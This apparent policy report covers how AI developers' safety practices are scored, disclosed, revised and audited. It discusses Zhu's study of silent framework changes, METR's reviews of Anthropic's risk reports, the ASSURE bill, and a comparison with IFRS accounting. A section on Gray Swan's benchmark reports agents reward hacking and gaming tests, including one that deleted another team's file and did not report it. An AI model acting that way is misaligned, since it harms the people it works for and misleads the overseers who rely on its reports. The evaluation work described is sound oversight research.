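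The AI Safety Index has also had mixed results. Five companies answered its survey in December 2025, which Cumming (2025), speaking for the Institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called "a win for transparency". Five companies again responded in July 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. The top three companies' scores barely changed between the two editions. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development since the Institute began grading them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

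Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition as its score went from 1.10 to 1.32, and the Institute praised the company's fuller safety framework. This looks more like a success for the Index, but Meta and four other companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the law may have caused the improvement. A better test of a scorecard's influence would compare practices it counts with similar practices that neither it nor the law covers.

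#### Better practices or better documents

A company can raise some of its scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* with very little change in what it does, for example by answering the Institute's survey or publishing a whistleblowing policy it already has. The July 2025 edition credited OpenAI as the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy lets employees read what protection they have, but it doesn't show that the protection works.

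In the Transparency Index, too, companies that wrote their own reports and engaged with the researchers scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the effort companies put in. Effort may not be the only reason for the higher scores, however, because open companies may be more willing to write reports.

SaferAI's study is the most vulnerable to this problem because it grades only text. Amazon got the highest score for protecting its models from theft, 74 percent, partly because it described its security over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. Another company could have equally good security but describe it in one line. Stelling and colleagues accept that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation, and they don't think outsiders can identify such promises without independent audits.

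The disclosure laws make empty promises riskier, but they also discourage the firm wording that scorecards reward. SaferAI gives more credit for "will" than for "may", while a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has good reason to prefer "may". A developer could therefore lose points for rewording its framework to reduce legal risk, even if its practices stayed the same.

#### The argument over the numbers

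In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

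Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100 percent, 50 percent or 37 percent would mean. Readers can tell what a SaferAI score on a single criterion means, because SaferAI defines each step of its scale and publishes the passage behind each score. The overall percentage in either scorecard is harder to interpret, because it combines things as different as encryption, audits and staff training. Two companies with the same total may have almost no strengths in common. Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18 percent with SaferAI, but Amazon scored far higher on security against theft, while Microsoft was the only one of the twelve companies to name executives responsible for particular risks.

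## How developers report changes to their own frameworks

A score for a safety framework applies only to the version that the scorers read. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve published frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have since replaced the versions that SaferAI scored, so six of its twelve scores are now out of date. In July 2026 Naver dropped its fixed testing schedule, one of the best commitments SaferAI had found. The scores for OpenAI's version 2 may soon be out of date too, once the company finishes the rewrite that Constantin reported.

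Contracts have the same problem. Suppose a hospital signed a contract in 2025 that required Meta to follow its published safety framework but didn't name a version. At the time, Meta's rule for a model that reached its high risk threshold was "Do not release". Since April 2026 the rule has been "Deploy with mitigations", which lets Meta release such a model once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. The hospital and Meta could disagree about which rule applies.

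Even a version number may not identify a framework's exact text. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with different text under the same label or web address. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected punctuation. But when Meta re-uploaded version 1.1 of its framework, it narrowed the scope to exclude models that only match the most capable existing ones. A customer relying on a framework should therefore save a dated copy.

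### Four ways to describe a revision

Seven of the twelve developers have published more than one labelled version, which gives 19 revisions. Developers described them in four ways:

- a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion (five revisions, all by Anthropic)
- a changelog that lists individual changes (six)
- prose, usually an announcement (four)
- no description at all (four, all by xAI)

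xAI's silence covered at least one important change. In August 2025 the company set a limit on dishonesty: it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no explanation. Outsiders had used that number to argue that the company was breaking its own policy.

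Anthropic's record is the fullest. Its policy page links to every version since 2023 and provides redlines for five of the eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

### How Zhu counted silent changes

Zhu compared the old and new texts of twelve revisions, covering 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force doesn't count as a material change.

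Zhu then asked what someone would learn about each material change from the developer's own account of the revision, without comparing the two texts.

| Class | What the reader would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog gives the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | That something changed in this area, but not how | Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" when it moved its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve |
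| Silent | Nothing about this change | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

A general statement can count as an announcement if it identifies a group of commitments and gives the direction of the change.

The silent revision rate has two forms, because people can disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
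- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

### OpenAI's revision as an example

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes between them, of which OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The strict omission rate, which counts partially announced changes as omissions, is 57 percent (24 of 42). The lenient rate counts only the 10 changes left out entirely and is 24 percent.

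OpenAI listed twelve changes in an appendix, and some of the entries are frank. In one, the company says it will "deprioritize safety drills". Another covers the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model. But OpenAI didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment on outside access. In the beta version, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Under version 2, it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

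OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. At least one reader, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, noticed the gaps without any formal method, and he told readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the appendix as a changelog.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Of the 32 changes Zhu traced to commitments in the beta version, 30 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment and two strengthened it. Both descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI also added ten new commitments.

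### Results for all the revisions

Zhu could calculate rates for eight of the twelve revisions.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
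| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions. Zhu left them out of the rates because there was no account of the changes to compare with the text, so the least forthcoming developer doesn't affect the average. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

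A developer's long explanation of changes to its framework can still leave a lot out. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words. In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to reinforce what had worked well and improve the policy where necessary, and it explained at length why it was loosening promises that bound it regardless of what competitors did. It didn't say that it had moved its commitments on security audits to the separate compliance framework.

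The evidence that listing helps is thin. Zhu cites the fact that developers that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates, but the correlation, −0.58 across eight revisions, shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. The gap between lists (61 percent) and prose (70 percent) could also be due to chance.

#### Weaker commitments and quieter announcements

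Across all twelve revisions, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. This figure doesn't show whether, or by how much, the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because it leaves out 173 new commitments and gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a promise to halt development. Meta, for example, weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57.

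Zhu's coding rules may also raise the share. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as weakening, though the share is still 70 percent without such cases. And Zhu treats a plain statement of practice, such as "we test every model", as the firmest kind of commitment, so any later change in its firmness can only be a weakening.

Google DeepMind weakened its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model crossed the threshold when progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives neither a number nor a specific period to measure against. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The change to the reference period matters even if removing "2x" does not, since "2x" was only an example and Zhu's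 rules treat a changed example as immaterial if the rule stays the same. The company also cut the words "can or", so the threshold no longer covers a model that could accelerate research but has not been used to do so.

Anthropic later defined its threshold for AI research as a doubling of the 2018–2024 pace. If Google DeepMind had kept its number, readers could have compared the two thresholds directly.

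In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers found similar changes in two of the same revisions. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety arguments "will be updated", but later wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI had committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but later said only that it "may" give testers unredacted versions of its publications. Both companies lost points. The researchers add that such a change may reflect a lesson learned or affect only the public text, and that outsiders can't easily tell without an explanation.

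Developers can have good reasons to loosen a commitment. Gallagher, whose article draws on policy changes tracked by the Midas Project, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. A looser rule could be safer than a strict one that pressures a company to misjudge its own test results.

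Developers announced weaker commitments less clearly than stronger ones, which is hard to justify. Under the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings were silent. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Developers usually mentioned the area in which they had weakened a commitment, but less often made clear that they had weakened it.

### How reliable the figures are

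Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed part of it by hand. Claude then coded everything three more times and recoded the disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. No person other than Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, independently coded any of the changes.

Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two other models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Even so, the models' strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, close to the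 58 percent under Zhu's codes.

The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent because it counts partially announced changes as silent.

Using Claude to judge its own maker is an obvious concern, since 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's revisions. Excluding Anthropic raises the strict rate slightly, to 66 percent, so its revisions don't explain the high overall rate. The models may still have judged Anthropic too leniently.

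The rate of silent changes also depends on whether they are counted by commitment or by section. If a developer changes three commitments in one section and announces only one, counting by commitment gives two silent changes. Counting by section gives none if one announcement is enough to cover the section, and it lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Counting by commitment is more useful to a customer who depends on one particular commitment, and counting by section is more useful to a reader who wants to know which parts of a document to reread.

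The sample is also very small, with eight revisions by six developers. The test Zhu used to compare weakenings with strengthenings treats every change as independent, although one team may have written the whole account of a revision. Some comparisons within a single revision involve very few changes. For instance, OpenAI strengthened only two commitments. Nobody has run the same analysis on another industry's policies, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusual.

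None of this shows that a company meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the changes they set out to make and overlook smaller ones that followed from them. They may also be proudest of the new parts. Zhu argues that oversight would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why changes that weaken a framework are harder to see than changes that strengthen it.

### Before and after January 2026

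SB 53, which requires developers to justify material modifications, took effect on January 1, 2026. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five after it.

This is no evidence that the law made accounts worse, because the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI appears only in the first group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the second. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent and Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent, but their combined rate hardly changed, from 61 percent before to 63 percent after.

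The law may not have applied to all five later revisions, since Anthropic doesn't name its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework the law requires. A developer can also meet the duty to explain a revision without listing what it changed, so the law gave companies little incentive to announce more.

### The missing versions of Anthropic's compliance framework

In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework was publicly available. The current version, dated July 24, 2026, includes a changelog covering three earlier versions, from December, March and June. When Zhu looked for those three versions, they were no longer on Anthropic's document portal.

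According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of its risk categories in March to fit its "evolving threat models". Without the December text, readers can't tell whether it raised or lowered them. Gallagher criticized the framework in the spring for defining risk tiers without binding safeguards, and a new reader can't check whether that criticism was fair to the version then in force.

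The gap matters more than it would for the voluntary policy, because the framework is the document the state can most clearly enforce. Anyone trying to show that Anthropic broke its framework in April 2026 would need the March version. California's attorney general could demand a copy, but a journalist or customer could not. Anthropic may simply have set up the portal to show only the latest file, and it does keep every version of its voluntary policy online.

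### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to this than SB 53 because signatories must record how and why they changed a framework, but a general description can satisfy that rule too.

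Listing material changes looks like modest work. The eight revisions averaged 49 of them, and Anthropic's version 3.0 had 86. A company that has just rewritten its policy should be able to list them, especially if AI models can write a first draft. SB 53 doesn't define "material", which could cause legal disputes. But Zhu's coders nearly always agreed on which changes were material when they had written rules, so a clear definition seems feasible.

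Descriptions of a change as strengthening or weakening a framework are harder to trust when they come from the developer. Google DeepMind might sincerely believe that it "sharpened" a threshold that Zhu considers weaker. A list that quotes the old and new wording side by side would let readers decide for themselves.

The duty to publish changes could also lead companies to write vaguer policies, or to put off revisions they ought to make, to avoid embarrassment. A developer with many precise commitments would have more changes to report than one with a vague framework.

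Redlines avoid most of these judgments, and software can produce one in seconds. Zhu tested their value on Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework. Anthropic's policy page described two minor clarifications and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but without it, two would have counted as silent under the strict measure. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* describes a similar earlier case, in which Anthropic dropped a promise to define its next level of safeguards by a certain point. The company's main version history didn't flag the change, although a redline PDF discussed it.

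Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. The redline for version 3.1 marks 15 passages, six of which are purely editorial. A redline of a complete rewrite, such as version 3.0, would mark almost every line, so a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would be more useful.

Anyone with two versions of a framework can list the changes between them, so the easiest reform would be to require developers to keep every dated version online. New York's new office might be able to do this through its power to add publication requirements. Outside groups could then make these lists themselves, as Zhu did.

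Gallagher's main complaint is that nothing in the law stops a company from weakening an inconvenient commitment. A list of changes wouldn't stop it either, but it would let customers object or change suppliers before relying on a promise the developer has already dropped.

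## Checking published claims from outside

A complete list of revisions would show what a developer has promised, but not whether it keeps its promises. A reader who has only the documents can't tell a company that tests its models thoroughly but writes little about it from one that publishes an admirable policy and ignores it.

xAI gave an example of a broken promise in July 2025, when it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a model report. A year earlier it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which ask companies to be open about how they carry out their safety policies. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI published no results at the time. If he was right, the company had failed to disclose its tests, which is a different failing from not running them. Outsiders had no way to find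 out.

xAI published a model report for Grok 4 on August 20, six weeks after the release. Its report on Grok Code Fast 1 followed later that month, and the company could have avoided the dispute over that model's dishonesty score by leaving the score out.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. It claims that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm that remained possible. One of these claims can hold even if another fails, so it matters which ones a reviewer finds convincing.

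In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

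Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This may be their most serious objection, because a "low" result is weak evidence of low risk if the assessment would have produced the same result when the risk was higher.

The withheld examples made the reviewers more pessimistic about Anthropic's monitoring layer in particular, which they thought was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who compared Anthropic's public report with a rival's would therefore have overrated Anthropic's monitoring. The customer might have overrated the rival's monitoring too, and it may be that no outsider has read the examples the rival withheld.

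Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments on the draft but kept its conclusions.

#### An earlier review with a similar result

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict about another part of an Anthropic risk report from February. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, that there was very little risk of the models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

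METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

In both cases the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. A summary that recorded only whether METR agreed would omit this.

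### More access, fewer published details

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts and to hold no equity in the company. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

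METR had wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose both that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

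Readers could see the whole October review, but its reviewers had seen relatively little. METR saw far more for its November assessment, though readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Even people with full access may disagree about what the evidence means. METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

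*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

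The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and a reader of the public version would have put the company below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

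#### Whether METR is independent enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. He argues that METR, an outside evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

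METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The October review appeared only because Anthropic chose not to veto it.

A reader also can't rank Anthropic against companies that METR hasn't examined in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. The assessment covered the same risk and the same four weeks at each participating company.

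### Gray Swan's test of many models

The security startup Gray Swan asks narrower questions about many more models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks that its researchers write and run. Each developer chooses its own tests and runs them under its own conditions, whereas Gray Swan can give every developer's models the same tasks. It keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

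One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

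The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated, for eight of the 20 models. Some of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
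| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A business choosing an agent can compare these figures more easily than anything in the developers' own reports. Every model faced the same scenarios, scoring and definition of cheating, and someone other than the developer ran the test. The results may also matter beyond small tasks. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

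The figures reveal much less about a developer's practices. Google DeepMind's three models in the table have cheating rates ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, although the company has one safety framework. A low rate could mean that the developer carefully trained its model not to cheat, that the model recognized the test, or that it was capable enough to finish the tasks honestly. Cheating rates also don't show how well a company protects its model weights or who can stop a release.

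As with average scores on hacking tests, a rate of 4 percent could mean that a model always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. A company could avoid using the first model for that kind of task, but it would have to check all of the second model's work.

The instructions given to a model can change its cheating rate a great deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, each under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. For four models, however, an instruction against cheating sometimes led to more of it. Gray Swan's ranking might therefore change under other instructions, even though its comparison is fair.

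Readers also have to trust Gray Swan, because nobody outside the company can inspect the private tasks. Gray Swan works in AI security, and its tracker lists a model under the name of its own product, Cygnet. It publishes an independence policy and a change log.

### A proposal for independent audits

An audit could check practices that a common test can't. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a system of such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, SaferAI and an AI insurance company, some of which could gain work from compulsory audits.

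The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, how it protects its data, and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Some audits justify more confidence than others, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels.

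| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
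| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review, which relied on a document Anthropic wrote, probably ranks near the bottom of this scale. Its November assessment looks closer to AAL-2. At both levels, a company trying to deceive its auditor might succeed.

Auditors would need access to the model's internals, records of training and computing power, and meeting minutes and other governance records. They would also need to interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. AI tools could also summarize records that the company can't share directly.

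A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want other ways of paying auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The public would get a summary or a redacted report in a standard structure, covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. Each finding would include the conditions under which it holds and would expire when they change, because a model update can make an audit misleading within days.

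#### Two true claims that don't compare

An audit can make two developers' claims more reliable and still leave them hard to compare. For example, two developers might each publish a figure for how well their filters work.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Published claim | Filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests | Filters stop 95 percent of dangerous requests |
| Test behind the claim | 1,000 plainly worded requests; the filters stopped 990 | 1,000 requests disguised by skilled attackers; the filters stopped 950 |
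| Auditor's finding | Accurate | Accurate |
| Result when the auditor runs B's requests on both | 80 percent | 95 percent |

Without the last row, a customer would see two verified figures and choose A, whose filters are weaker against a serious attacker. The audit correctly confirmed that neither company lied, but comparing them also required a common test.

The proposal allows outside checks, since auditors could choose their own measures rather than accept the company's. But if every auditor chose different measures, differences in the figures would reflect the auditors' choices instead of the developers' practices.

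Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on the test. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because a field can't develop standards from judgments that outsiders can't examine.

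Brundage and colleagues start from the opposite problem, that many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them. Anthropic's redactions in November show that both concerns are valid. METR learned things that no public document contained, but other researchers can't use most of that evidence to test METR's reasoning or build a better method.

### California's ASSURE Act

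California's legislators are considering whether to make outside evaluators compulsory. On December 7, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would revise SB 53. It is only a bill, and its terms may change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, who strongly endorses it, summarizes the main changes:

- developers would have to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company
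- enforcement would be stronger
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would count as a catastrophic risk
- the law would apply from 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the present threshold

Illinois already requires a yearly audit, but an embedded evaluator could follow a company's work as it happens. The Speaker of the California Assembly co-authored the bill, and its sponsors include the state's Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta. Several OpenAI employees and one Google DeepMind employee have spoken in favor of it, though their support doesn't commit their employers.

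One argument for making access mandatory is that companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite an evaluator in, and a company that has invited one can change its mind. A legal duty to admit evaluators would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a developer could no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. A careful company would also no longer bear the cost and the risk to its secrets alone. Bonta has a practical reason to want evaluators inside companies, since he alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knew about.

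Opponents can point out that few people are qualified for the work. Brundage and colleagues, who favor audits, warn that the supply of auditors must grow quickly without losing quality, and that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". If Cotra is right about the science, the state would be ordering evaluators to apply standards that don't exist yet. Companies may add that every outsider with an employee's access could leak secrets, including some that would help a competitor move faster.

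Another objection is that such rules protect the largest developers from smaller rivals. Mowshowitz anticipates this and replies that the bill meaningfully restricts only frontier developers, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The lower computing threshold weakens his reply somewhat, because it could cover companies that SB 53 does not.

Outside evaluations would be most useful for comparing developers if evaluators had to answer the same questions at every company and publish the answers in the same form. Letting each company redact its evaluator's evidence as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's would make them much less useful.

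## Mandatory disclosure in other industries: company accounts and toxic emissions

Two older disclosure regimes have run long enough for researchers to measure their effects. Many countries require publicly traded companies to prepare their accounts under common international standards, and the United States requires factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. In both cases, the usefulness of the published figures has depended heavily on whether anyone checked them.

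### The move to common accounting standards

Before 2005, listed companies in different European countries often prepared their accounts under different national rules. That year, the European Union began requiring them to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), partly to make accounts easier to compare across borders. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Accounting Standards Advisory Forum*.

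*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) tested whether investors benefited when more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries had to switch to IFRS. Its main measure was liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a share. Better accounts should improve liquidity because investors worry less that the other side of a trade knows something they don't.

All the listed companies in a country had to switch at about the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. Daske and colleagues compared changes at these companies with changes at companies in countries that didn't require IFRS, and at companies in adopting countries whose financial year ended too late for them to have switched yet. Between 2004 and 2005, for example, the share of trading days on which a company's share price didn't move fell from 31.2 to 27.7 percent for companies that had to switch,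 and from 35.2 to 33.8 percent for a comparison group outside the adopting countries. The first group therefore improved by 2.1 percentage points more.

The estimates in the table also adjust for company size, trading volume and other differences.

| Measure | Median before the switch | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the share price didn't move | 27% | Down 1 percentage point |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.94% of the price | Down 0.12 points |
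| Total cost of buying and selling a share | 4.23% of the price | Down 0.12 points |

These are improvements of about 3 to 6 percent. The evidence was weaker for the cost of capital, which is the return that investors demand. The cost of capital rose in the year of the switch. It fell, by 0.26 percentage points, only when the researchers measured the effect from a year earlier, on the theory that investors had anticipated the change.

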